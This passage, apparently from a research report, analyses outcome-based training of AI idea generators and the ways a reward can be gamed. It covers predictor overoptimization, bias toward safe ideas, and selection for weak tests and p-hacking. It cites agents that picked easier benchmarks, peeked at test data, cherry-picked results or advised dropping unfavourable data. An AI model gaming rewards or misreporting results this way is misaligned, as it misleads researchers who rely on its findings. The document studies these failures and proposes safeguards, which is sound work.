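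The trained proposer beat GPT-6-sol, the model that supplied its rewards. The real experiments and predictions cost about $40,000, and the training cost another $16,000.

The trained proposer's lead on ordinary models is uneven. About four-fifths of the total gain came from one family, Qwen3, which accounted for 12 of the 60 test points. Without Qwen3, the trained proposer averaged 4.42 and the best alternative averaged 3.09. On NanoChat, the trained proposer's ideas made the models slightly worse on average. Compared point by point with GPT-6-sol given 300 records, it won only 51.7% of the time.

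But the Qwen3 result does not seem to depend on training on that family. A second proposer, trained without any Qwen3 experiments, still gained 53.72 on Qwen3, while GPT-6-sol with records from the other families gained 21.63.

### How optimization finds the predictor's errors

Choosing the idea with the highest predicted gain favours overestimates, even when the predictor has no bias. Suppose the true gains of 100 ideas and the predictor's errors both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The top-ranked idea will have a predicted gain of about 3.5 on average, but a real gain of about 1.8. It ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its predicted gain was too high by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect and recommends shrinking each estimate towards the average, which in this example means halving it.

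As with a judge's random errors, the top idea is still a good choice. Things go wrong when the predictor is less accurate on some ideas than on others. Suppose 10 of the 100 ideas are unlike anything in its records, and its errors on those have a standard deviation of 3:

| | Predicted gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked of the 90 familiar ideas | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Top-ranked of the 10 unfamiliar ideas | 4.9 | 0.5 |

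An unfamiliar idea now ranks first about three-quarters of the time, even though the best-rated familiar idea is worth more than three times as much on average.

Training repeats this selection thousands of times, and with each update the proposer produces more ideas of the kind the predictor overrates. Gao and colleagues measured this overoptimization, and Lin and colleagues observed it with real experiments. They trained a second proposer against a predictor whose records stayed fixed at the first 100. The predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time after 16 steps, but only 37% of the time after 128 steps, so by then training was favoring the worse proposal more often than the better one.

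One change to NanoChat's optimizer settings shows how this happened. The first records contained no example of the change, and the predictor gave it a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, although its real reward was about −1.46. By step 64, its share of the proposals for NanoChat had grown from 30% to 79%.

Collecting more data in advance improves results only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit on the true gain from optimizing against a reward model. The limit grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. If every comparison is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 41%. The derivation assumes that the comparisons were chosen without knowing which ideas the generator would propose, so a developer can do better by testing the ideas it is proposing now.

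### Keeping the predictor honest

#### Testing the current generator's best-rated ideas

In Lin and colleagues' main run, the first round of new experiments included seven proposals with the overrated NanoChat change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor then gave the change a score of −1.66, and its share of proposals fell to 8% by step 64. At step 128, the predictor still picked the better of two proposals 61% of the time using the updated records, compared with the 44% it would have achieved on the same proposals using the original records.

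Testing randomly chosen proposals worked much less well, with an average gain on ordinary models of 10.84 instead of 17.06 for the same number of experiments. Random choice missed the NanoChat change in the first round. It also picked up a misleading 1.43% improvement on a training task from an alternative to one model's attention mechanism. The predictor began to favour that change, which appeared in 53% of the test proposals for that family and made the models worse on average. Each new record came from a single run, so it would be sensible to repeat surprising successes before recording them.

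#### Mixing in real rewards

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents that write programs for machine-learning competitions. They ran the programs in about 10% of the groups and used predicted scores for the others. They used the real scores to build a curve that converts predicted scores into realistic ones. They also gave the real scores more weight than the predicted ones in each update, and increased that weight when the predictions became less accurate.

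| Reward for the 9-billion-parameter agent | Average score on new competitions | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.6 | None |
| Predictions only | 16.1 | 330 |
| Predictions with 10% real scores, uncorrected | 16.8 | Not reported |
| Real scores only | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predictions with 10% real scores, corrected | 21.6 | 349 |

Adding real scores helped little until Yang and colleagues also used them to correct the predictions. According to their theory, this is because random errors average out, but a consistent bias limits the final score however long training lasts. Under the same theory, corrected predictions should eventually match real scores, not beat them, so the 2.8-point lead may be partly luck.

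Their curve can stretch or flatten the gaps between predictions, but it never reverses the order of two ideas, so it could not repair a predictor that ranks the current ideas backwards. At best it would flatten the predictions into ties, and the generator would learn only from the real scores.

#### Penalizing uncertainty

Another safeguard is to lower the reward where the predictor is unsure, a principle that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls pessimism. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) writes the penalized reward as

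$$\hat r - \lambda\alpha$$

where $\hat r$ is the prediction, $\alpha$ its uncertainty and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. In the example of the 100 ideas, with $\lambda = 1$, the top unfamiliar idea falls from 4.9 to 1.9 and the top familiar one from 3.5 to 2.5, which puts them in the right order.

A developer can estimate the uncertainty by training several predictors and measuring how much they disagree, though this misses any error they all share. Penalizing uncertainty also discourages unfamiliar ideas, including good ones. Setting aside some experiments for ideas with high predictions and high uncertainty would reduce this problem and provide useful new records.

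### When this is outcome training

Rewarding a generator for predicted results counts as training on outcomes only while researchers keep updating the predictor with real results from the generator's current ideas. Once they stop, the reward is again a judgment of how promising untested ideas are, even if the predictor was trained on thousands of real experiments.

By this standard, Lin and colleagues' main run counts as outcome training, although only about one proposal in 250 was actually tested. Their run with fixed records started with a predictor based on real outcomes but gradually became training on judged promise. Using Wen and colleagues' system as a fixed reward model would carry the same risk. Asking an ordinary language model to guess results without any records would be training on judged promise from the start.

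A developer therefore has to check the predictor against the current ideas. Distinguishing 61% ranking accuracy from chance takes about 160 separate pairs, or 320 experiments. Measuring the gap between the average predicted reward and the average real reward takes far fewer. In the run with fixed records, that gap reached about 2 points by step 96. Testing 16 randomly chosen proposals is enough to measure it to within about 1 point if individual errors have a standard deviation of 2. These should be separate from the top-rated proposals used for correction, which would look overrated even if the predictor were unbiased.

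## Keeping the generator from settling on safe ideas

Testing a generator's current ideas keeps the reward accurate, but even an accurate reward can favor small, easily confirmed ideas. Suppose a safe idea has a 90% chance of working and is worth 1 if it does, while a risky idea has a 2% chance and is worth 30. The average reward is 0.9 for the safe idea and 0.6 for the risky one, so training on average reward favors the safe idea. Yet 100 risky attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one large success ($1 - 0.98^{100}$), which safe attempts can't produce.

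GRPO adds its own bias toward safe ideas. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, no idea in a group of eight can get an advantage above $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, whether it is worth 30 or 3,000. A group of four safe and four risky ideas contains no large success 92% of the time, and the risky ideas then almost always get negative advantages. Even if a large success were worth 3,000, so that a risky idea would be worth 60 on average, GRPO would still favor the safe one. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem by skipping the division.

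This is one way diversity collapse can happen, where a generator converges on a few similar ideas. In Si and colleagues' pre-training run, for example, two stock ideas came to dominate.

### Rewarding what a result teaches

A pass-or-fail reward ignores how valuable a success would be. The safe idea earns 0.9 on average, the risky one 0.02, and a claim that everyone already believes earns almost 1.

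An alternative is to score the information in the result. If a forecaster gave the idea a chance $p$ before the test, a success provides $-\log_2 p$ bits and a failure provides $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits. With accurate forecasts, four ideas would score as follows:

| Idea | Average pass-or-fail reward | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain (99%) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
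| Safe (90%) | 0.90 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| Open question (50%) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Risky (2%) | 0.02 | 5.64 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The near-certain idea falls from first place to last, and the open question moves to the top. Although confirming a risky idea provides 37 times as much information as confirming a safe one, the risky idea scores lower on average because it usually fails, and those failures teach little. Multiplying by importance would put it ahead of the safe idea, at $30 \times 0.14 \approx 4.2$ against 0.47. But someone has to estimate the importance, so the score would again depend on judged promise.

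The forecast should come from a separate model, because a generator that made its own forecasts could get more reward by understating its ideas' chances of success. Surprising successes also need a second test, because false positives outnumber real successes among very unlikely ideas.

### How scientists respond to similar incentives

Scientists also face a choice between steady output and rare breakthroughs. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished ones funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI tolerates early failure and judges researchers over a longer period, while NIH grants have shorter review cycles and specify what the researcher will deliver.

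HHMI's researchers produced 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups and compared changes over time, but researchers were not randomly assigned to HHMI. HHMI picks people it expects to do well and also gives them more freedom, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from its patience.

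Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, used millions of biomedical articles from 30 years to build a network of molecules in which each experiment can reveal a link. They found that scientists mostly explored the neighborhood of molecules that were already important. They then simulated thousands of other strategies and found that riskier, less repetitive ones uncovered mature parts of the network more efficiently. The data on what scientists chose are descriptive, and the claim that other choices would have been faster depends on the simulation.

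AI may already be narrowing research. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. They found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.85 times as many citations, but that AI adoption is associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists (University of Chicago, *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*). These are correlations, and researchers who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway or may work on popular topics with plenty of data.

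AI can also broaden research. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. This comparison is better evidence of cause and effect, if research on the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They have found no similar shift in early drug development so far.

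### Rewarding the best of several ideas

A developer who cares about the best result can reward that directly. The objective called max@k is the expected value of the best of $k$ ideas:

| Ideas tried ($k$) | Best safe idea, on average | Best risky idea, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 5.49 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 26.02 |

The risky idea is ahead from $k = 2$. But this works only if the reward reflects how valuable each success is. With pass-or-fail rewards, max@k becomes pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, or $1 - (1-p)^k$. As Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain, the pass@k update for a single prompt is the ordinary update multiplied by

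$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k = 4$, this multiplier is 0.004 for a research question on which 90% of ideas succeed and 3.76 for one on which 2% succeed. Training therefore concentrates on harder questions, but within each question it still favors the ideas most likely to succeed.

For graded rewards, *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) starts from an idea's expected improvement, the average amount by which it beats the best of $k-1$ others from its group. Suppose a group of eight contains four safe successes worth 1 and four failures. With $k = 4$, each safe success has an expected improvement of only 0.11, because the three others usually include another success. If one of the failures had instead been a success worth 30, its expected improvement would be about 29, and that of each safe success would be only 0.03.

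The MaxPO method then subtracts a baseline so that the advantages in each group add up to zero. Compared with an earlier method without the baseline, this reduced the random variation in updates by 77.4% on a small Llama model. It also raised the chance of solving a mathematics problem within 256 attempts by 2.4% on that model and 5.2% on a Qwen model.

MaxPO needs a group of more than $k$ ideas for every prompt. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues avoid this requirement in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) by measuring how well the original model does on each prompt and then adjusting the rewards or the training penalty. In one version, training needs only one new answer per prompt. Models trained with $k > 1$ usually gained less on a single attempt but did better when allowed many attempts.

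This approach has two drawbacks for research ideas. First, the initial measurement requires testing a batch of ideas for every question, which is easy for mathematics problems but not for experiments. Second, for graded rewards, the method Matrenok and colleagues tested scores an answer by the share of the original model's answers it beats, so an idea that beats them all gets the same score whether it is slightly better or thirty times better.

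Training for the best of several attempts can also make the typical attempt worse. Barakat and colleagues show that this happens when updates that improve performance on hard prompts reduce it on easy ones, because all prompts share the same model. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 10% to 11% and lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 88%. The average success rate falls from 50% to 49.5%, but the average chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 78% to 80%.

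### Giving large successes more weight

An entropic objective gives each idea a weight that grows exponentially with its reward $R$:

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \qquad w = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}$$

An idea's advantage is $w - 1$ before any penalty for moving away from the original model. Dividing $J_\beta$ by $\beta$ gives a score in the same units as the reward. With $\beta = 0.01$, the safe idea scores 0.90 and the risky one 0.70, close to their average rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, the safe idea still scores 0.90, but the risky one scores 3.23. The risky idea ranks higher once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.026.

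*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) uses this objective in TTT-Discover, which trains a model on one problem and keeps only the best solution. The researchers could not find a fixed $\beta$ that worked well across tasks, so the system chooses one for each starting point by limiting how much an update can change the model.

TTT-Discover also keeps an archive of past solutions and starts new attempts from them. It picks the solution $s$ with the highest value of

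$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

Here $Q$ is the best reward reached from that solution, $P$ is higher for solutions that rank well, $n$ counts the attempts made from it or its descendants, $T$ is the total number of attempts, and $c$ controls how much the system explores. Suppose $c = 0.2$ and $T = 24$. A solution with $Q = 0.80$, $P = 0.6$ and $n = 20$ scores 0.83. One with $Q = 0.70$, $P = 0.4$ and $n = 1$ scores 0.90, so the system makes its next attempt from this less-explored solution.

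To see which parts mattered, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed them one at a time on a task where the model writes a fast program for a graphics chip:

| Version | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1,203 |
| Fixed $\beta$ | 1,484 |
| Average reward, with archive | 1,986 |
| Archive without training | 2,061 |
| Entropic objective, no archive | 5,274 |
| Average reward, no archive | 5,329 |
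| Best human program | 1,371 |

The entropic objective helped a lot when used with the archive, but hardly at all without it. These results come from one task, and more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

A run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500 because each program is cheap to check. If each attempt cost $127, like a typical experiment in the research world model study, the run would cost about $3.3 million. Exponential weights also magnify lucky results, so noisy experiments would need repeating.

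### Adding a bonus for unfamiliar ideas

An archive and an entropic objective do not guarantee variety. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) ran TTT-Discover on four mathematics problems. By the end, a single family of solutions made up 82 to 93% of correct attempts.

Their remedy trains five small add-ons to the same model and rewards attempts on which the resulting versions disagree. At each word, the disagreement is

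$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, $p_k$ is version $k$'s prediction, $\bar p$ is the average prediction and $K$ is the number of versions. If two versions both give two words a 50% chance each, the disagreement is 0, because they are unsure in the same way. If one is certain of the first word and the other is certain of the second, the disagreement is 1 bit. A separate training term keeps the versions different, since without it they became nearly identical within two rounds.

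The bonus preserved variety. At the end, the mix of solutions was as varied as about 2.7 equally common families, compared with 1.6 for ordinary TTT-Discover. The best scores changed much less. The last column shows the longer runs by Yuksekgonul and colleagues with the same base model, converted to the same scale, where higher is better:

| Problem | Ordinary, 384 attempts | With bonus, 384 attempts | Ordinary, 25,600 attempts |
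|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.6643 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.9472 |
| Circle packing | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 2.6360 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 2.6251 |

The bonus improved three of the four scores by less than half a percent each, with one run per problem. On circle packing, the short run with the bonus nearly matched the long run with far fewer attempts, but on the other problems both short runs did much worse than the long run. The results don't show whether the bonus would still help in a full-length run. The bonus also requires about five times as many add-on weights, and all five versions have to score every attempt.

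A disagreement bonus can conflict with the uncertainty penalty for predicted rewards, because the penalty lowers the scores of unfamiliar ideas. A developer can use both by giving the bonus only to ideas that will be tested in a real experiment and applying the penalty to the rest.

### Setting aside a budget for risky ideas

The simplest remedy is to reserve some experiments for risky ideas. With 100 experiments, the opening example gives:

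| Safe experiments | Risky experiments | Expected total value | Chance of a large success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90 | 0% |
| 80 | 20 | 84 | 33% |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 64% |
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 87% |

Reserving 20 experiments for risky ideas lowers the expected value by 7% and gives a one-in-three chance of a large success. The developer should compute advantages separately for each budget, so that training compares risky ideas only with each other. A separate forecaster should decide which ideas count as risky. Otherwise the generator will learn to submit safe ideas to the risky budget, where they would easily outscore the risky ones. The risky budget also needs large groups, because few small ones would contain a success.

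In *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), the sociologist James Evans, who worked on the molecule study, suggested similar arrangements for people. He suggested rewarding groups, as Bell Labs did, and funding researchers independently of their projects so that they could spread risk across several projects.

### When safe ideas are the better choice

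Many laboratories need reliable, incremental ideas. In the opening example, 100 safe experiments are worth 90 in total and 100 risky ones are worth 60. If the laboratory can use every success, average reward correctly ranks the safe set higher. If the gains also compound, ninety separate improvements of 1% multiply performance by about 2.4. A best-case objective makes more sense when the successes overlap, for example if ninety ideas all fix the same weakness and the laboratory can use only one.

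Small budgets also favor safe ideas. Ten risky experiments have only an 18% chance of producing a large success, while ten safe ones produce about nine small successes. Barakat and colleagues similarly argue that the first attempt matters because users may have little time or money for more, and there may be no reliable way to tell which of several answers is right.

However, the case for safe ideas depends on the estimates. The risky idea has the higher average if a large success is worth more than 45 instead of 30, or if its chance is above 3% instead of 2%, and few developers could estimate either figure that precisely. They can much more easily find out how many ideas the laboratory can test. A sensible starting point is $k = 5$ if the laboratory will test five ideas for each question and use only the best, but $k$ should be 1 if it will use every idea that works.

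## Checking whether the reward selects for unreliable methods

Safe and risky ideas both have to pass a test to earn a reward. A generator that also designs the test can earn more by making it easier to pass, for example by using a weak baseline or trying several analyses of the same data. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever preceded a positive result, including bad methods.

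### How careless laboratories take over

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that the same thing happens to human scientists. They simulated 100 laboratories that compete to publish. Methods spread because new laboratories copy successful ones, even though nobody cheats or changes methods on purpose.

Each laboratory has a power $W$, its chance of detecting a true effect, and an effort $e$ from 1 to 100. Effort reduces false positives but slows the work down:

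$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)e} \qquad\qquad h = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that a false hypothesis gives a positive result, and $h$ is the chance that the laboratory starts a study in a given time step. Laboratories begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives $\alpha = 0.05$. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Each time step works like this:

1. Laboratories run their studies. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each publication pays 1 point.
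2. The oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes.
3. A new laboratory copies the one with the most points among another random ten, occasionally with a small random change.

The formulas show what this rewards when power stays at 0.8:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Publications per time step | Share of publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
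| 1 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, a laboratory that makes the minimum effort publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times for a million steps each. Effort collapsed, and false discoveries came to dominate the literature. When they held effort constant and let statistical power change instead, laboratories ended up declaring every hypothesis true.

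In this model, careless laboratories also publish more *true* results, because they run more studies and power doesn't depend on effort. Counting only true discoveries would therefore not reveal the problem, so false ones have to count against a laboratory too.

### Why replication and penalties were not enough

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat published studies. Journals published every replication, and each one earned the laboratory that ran it half a point. A laboratory gained 0.1 points when a replication confirmed its own result and lost 100 when a replication failed to confirm it. Effort still collapsed, though it fell more slowly when 25% or 50% of each laboratory's studies had to be replications. It ended up just as low.

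A simpler simulation without copying showed why. With enough replication, careful laboratories earned more on average than careless ones, but the few careless laboratories that escaped detection by luck earned the most. Copying the highest earner of ten laboratories therefore spreads careless methods.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed the main result. They also found a coding error. The original paper reported that replication slowly rose to about 8% of studies, but in the corrected version it rises to nearly 100% and then falls. At first, replicating a study earns a guaranteed half point, which is worth more on average than the 12.5% chance of a full point from testing a new hypothesis. Ignoring penalties, new hypotheses earn more once effort drops below about 3.6,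 because more than half of all new studies then come out positive. The replications were also done carelessly, so a developer who pays for retests needs to check their quality too.

### What the historical data show

Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24% and showed no sign of improving over the period, even though a widely cited paper had warned about low power in 1962.

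The data fit their argument but don't prove it, because they show that a bad practice persisted without showing that competition to publish was the cause. Power also stayed flat rather than falling, and studies of larger effects had more than a 24% chance of detecting them. *Reproducibility of science* quotes a separate model, which predicts that researchers would maximize career success by running studies with 10–40% power, and that half of their published conclusions would then be wrong.

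### From laboratories to idea generators

| Simulated laboratories | Outcome training |
|---|---|
| A laboratory's methods | The kinds of proposal the generator tends to write |
| Effort | The choice of sample size, dataset, baseline and analysis |
| Points for publishing | Reward for a positive result |
| Copying the best of ten laboratories | A training update towards the better ideas in a group |
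| Small random changes | Variety among the sampled ideas |

There is some evidence that AI agents make the bad choices this process could reinforce. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) tested two open-source research systems and found that they picked easier benchmarks, looked at test data during training, misused metrics and selected results after the fact. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff analyze product experiments and sometimes recommended removing the days with unfavourable readings.

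*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports better behavior from agents on two research projects, which started with marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. Seven of the 11 people asked had expected the agents to cherry-pick or manipulate their analyses. Neither finding shows what happens to an agent after thousands of updates that reward positive results.

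#### When the generator cannot choose the test

The comparison with laboratories breaks down if the developer fixes the executor and the evaluation, as Si and colleagues did for their language-model training tasks. If a share $b$ of the generator's ideas are true, the chance of a positive result is

$$bW + (1-b)\alpha = \alpha + b(W - \alpha)$$

With $W$ and $\alpha$ fixed, the generator can raise its reward only by raising $b$, which means proposing more true ideas. The reward therefore now selects for what the developer wants.

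A fixed test can still have different error rates for different ideas. Suppose an idea passes if it beats a precisely measured baseline by 0.02, and results normally vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. A useless idea then passes 2.3% of the time. A useless idea that also makes training erratic, doubling the standard deviation, passes 16% of the time. Averaging several runs of each idea reduces the advantage of erratic ideas.

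#### Why penalties work differently under GRPO

GRPO learns from every idea in a group, not just the best one, so a few ideas that avoid a penalty by luck matter less than in the simulation. But dividing by the group's standard deviation weakens rare, heavy penalties, just as it limits the credit for rare, large successes.

Suppose a developer retests 1% of positive results and subtracts 100 points from any that prove false. On average, this cancels the 1 point that a false positive receives. But ordinary GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which limits the effect of a large penalty. In a group of eight with four false positives and four negatives, each false positive gets an advantage of +1 if none is retested. If a retest exposes one, its advantage is −2.65, and a penalty of 1,000 would barely change that. Averaged over many such groups, a false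 positive still gets about +0.95. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the average is 0. With ordinary GRPO, it is better to retest often and apply moderate penalties.

### Comparing strong and weak tests

Suppose two generators can each use 10,000 units of data, where a unit might be one participant. One proposes strong tests that use 100 units each and have 80% power. The other proposes weak tests that use 20 units each and have 24% power, the historical average. As in the replication example, 10% of ideas are true, and false ideas test positive 5% of the time. Each positive result earns 1 point. In the last two columns, each test also uses 50 units for set-up.

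| | Strong tests | Weak tests | Strong tests, with set-up cost | Weak tests, with set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 100 | 500 | 67 | 143 |
| Positives | 12.5 | 34.5 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| True positives | 8 | 12 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Share of positives that are false | 36% | 65% | 36% | 65% |
| Reward per 1,000 units | 1.25 | 3.45 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

When there are no set-up costs, weak tests earn almost three times as much reward and find more true ideas. They can be a sensible way to screen ideas if someone retests the positives. Once set-up costs are included, weak tests find fewer true ideas but still earn more reward, so training would favor the worse generator.

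Whether the reward selects for unreliable methods depends on what counts as one idea. If every proposal contains one test, GRPO favors strong tests, because they come out positive 12.5% of the time and weak ones only 6.9%. But the reward can favor weak tests if a proposal can divide its budget. A budget of 100 units covers either one strong test, with a 12.5% chance of a positive result, or five weak tests of different ideas, with a 30% chance of at least one positive result.

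Rewarding the size of the measured effect adds to the problem. A weak test has so little data that a true effect reaches significance only if it looks at least 57% larger than it really is.

### Rewarding rigor as well as results

In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) tested whether reforms could stop the decline while career success still depends on publishing. In their model, laboratories need grants to run studies, and new laboratories inherit the false-positive rate itself from existing ones.

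Publishing negative results helped only when journals treated them almost the same as positive ones. The formulas imply that if journals publish 90% of negatives, a laboratory that declares every false hypothesis true still publishes about 9% more than a careful one. Better peer review had the same limitation. If reviewers catch 90% of errors but journals publish no negatives, the careless laboratory still publishes twice as much as the careful one. In many cases these reforms reduced false findings in the literature without improving the laboratories' methods, so the false findings would return if journals weakened the reforms.

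Funders had more influence. Giving grants at random worked no better in the long run than giving them to the laboratories with the most publications. Giving them to the most rigorous laboratories kept false discoveries low, especially when grants were small. A lottery that excluded laboratories with high false-positive rates was a compromise that also worked well. Even a lenient 30% limit on that rate often cut the share of false discoveries by 60% compared with an open lottery.

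In the model, rigor doesn't slow research down and funders can see each laboratory's false-positive rate. Real funders can't see this rate, but a developer can measure a generator's rate by giving it problems with no real effect to find. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) tested four AI research agents in finance this way. When nothing could predict returns, all four reported a successful forecast more often than a conventional statistical test did. At matched false-positive rates, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better than the conventional test at finding real predictors, and the fourth was worse.

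### When competition produces good science

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, are more optimistic. In their model, effort also helps a laboratory choose better hypotheses. The chance that a hypothesis is true is

$$P(T) = \frac{b_0 + b_1(e-1)}{e}$$

where $b_0$ is the chance at minimum effort and $b_1$ is the most that effort can achieve. With $b_0 = 0.01$ and $b_1 = 0.25$, an effort of 1 gives a 1% chance, an effort of 2 gives 13% and an effort of 10 gives 23%.

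Careless methods took over whether every hypothesis had a 1% or a 25% chance of being true. But careful methods survived when laboratories had to work to find the better hypotheses. A careful laboratory that cuts its effort slightly tests fewer true hypotheses and still rejects most of the false ones, so it publishes less. Replication alone did not preserve good science, though it helped when laboratories could also choose better hypotheses.

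This is encouraging for a generator that can read the literature before proposing ideas, but the result may not carry over to GRPO. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, a laboratory that makes the minimum effort gets a positive result from every study, while careful laboratories get one from at most about 28% of studies in the example above. Careful methods survive because laboratories change in small steps, and a small cut in effort doesn't benefit them. A language model can write a careful proposal and a worthless one in the same group, and GRPO will reinforce whichever scores higher, so the developer has to rule out the worthless tests.

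### Models that include AI researchers

Several models from 2026 add AI to the competition. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) predict that AI's effect on quality depends on which part of the work it makes easier. They expect researchers who can work faster to refine each paper less, because their time becomes more valuable elsewhere, but they expect researchers to become more selective about what they publish in fields where AI mainly helps them find promising projects.

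In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model authors and reviewers who adapt to each other. Authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and judging by appearances. Designing work for acceptance and judging by appearances can reinforce each other, and partial reforms may then fail to break the cycle. Careful audits and rewards for reviewers can reverse it, and temporary support can have a lasting effect if it is large enough. A developer who retrains a judge on the generator's successful proposals could create a similar cycle.

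AI can also make replications less independent. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models papers written with the same AI as sharing its errors. Normally, a false idea has a 5% chance of passing a second test. If half of the false positives come from a mistake that the second executor would repeat, about 53% of them pass the second test. Retests should therefore use a different model and, where possible, different code and data.

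Slow checking lets errors accumulate. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) estimates the amount of spurious evidence in circulation by multiplying the publication rate, the error per item and the average time that errors last. By the same reasoning, if a training set gains 10 false positives a week and each takes 12 weeks to correct, it contains about 120 at any time.

These models describe mechanisms and don't measure how common the problem is. None of them simulates the training of an idea generator.

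### Warning signs

The clearest sign is that the generator gets more positive results while fewer of them survive a retest. The retests should cover a random sample of positives. Other signs are:

- proposals that use smaller samples, noisier datasets or weaker baselines than earlier ones
- a growing number of tests or subgroups per proposal
- results that cluster just below the significance threshold
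- measured effects that shrink more on retesting than they used to

The developer can also shuffle the labels in 100 datasets, so that no real effect remains, and ask the generator to design and analyze a test for each. The chance of 11 or more positives is about 1% if the false-positive rate is 5%, and about 99% if the rate has risen to 20%. The developer should also include datasets with known effects, because a generator that never reports a positive result would otherwise get a perfect score.

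### Design rules

It is safest to have the generator propose the hypothesis and someone else design the test. Where that isn't practical, the developer can make unreliable tests earn less reward.

**The reward should deduct points for every test.** In the example without set-up costs, strong and weak tests earn the same total if the deduction is 0.055 points per test. A larger deduction favors strong tests, but above 0.125 even those lose points on average. The deduction should apply to every comparison, including those that the generator leaves out of its report. Twenty independent comparisons on data that contain no effect have a 64% chance of producing at least one positive.

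**The significance threshold should tighten as tests accumulate.** *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives an example in which an AI system tests five ways to improve a classifier. One has a p-value of 0.048, which passes the usual threshold of 0.05 but fails the adjusted threshold of about 0.0025. The software should apply the adjusted threshold automatically so that the generator can't skip it.

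**The analysis and the rule for reaching a verdict should be fixed in advance.** *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) asked two agents to look for the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed, but one agent's overall verdict flipped, so a script should turn the numbers into a verdict. Registering the plan does little good if the generator has already tried it on the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) makes this point about studies of language models, because researchers can query a model repeatedly before they register anything. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. For other research, the developer can keep the test data hidden until the plan is final.

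**Reward informative negatives.** One way is to score how much a result changes the probability that the idea is true. If $p$ is the probability before the test and $q$ the probability after it, the reward is

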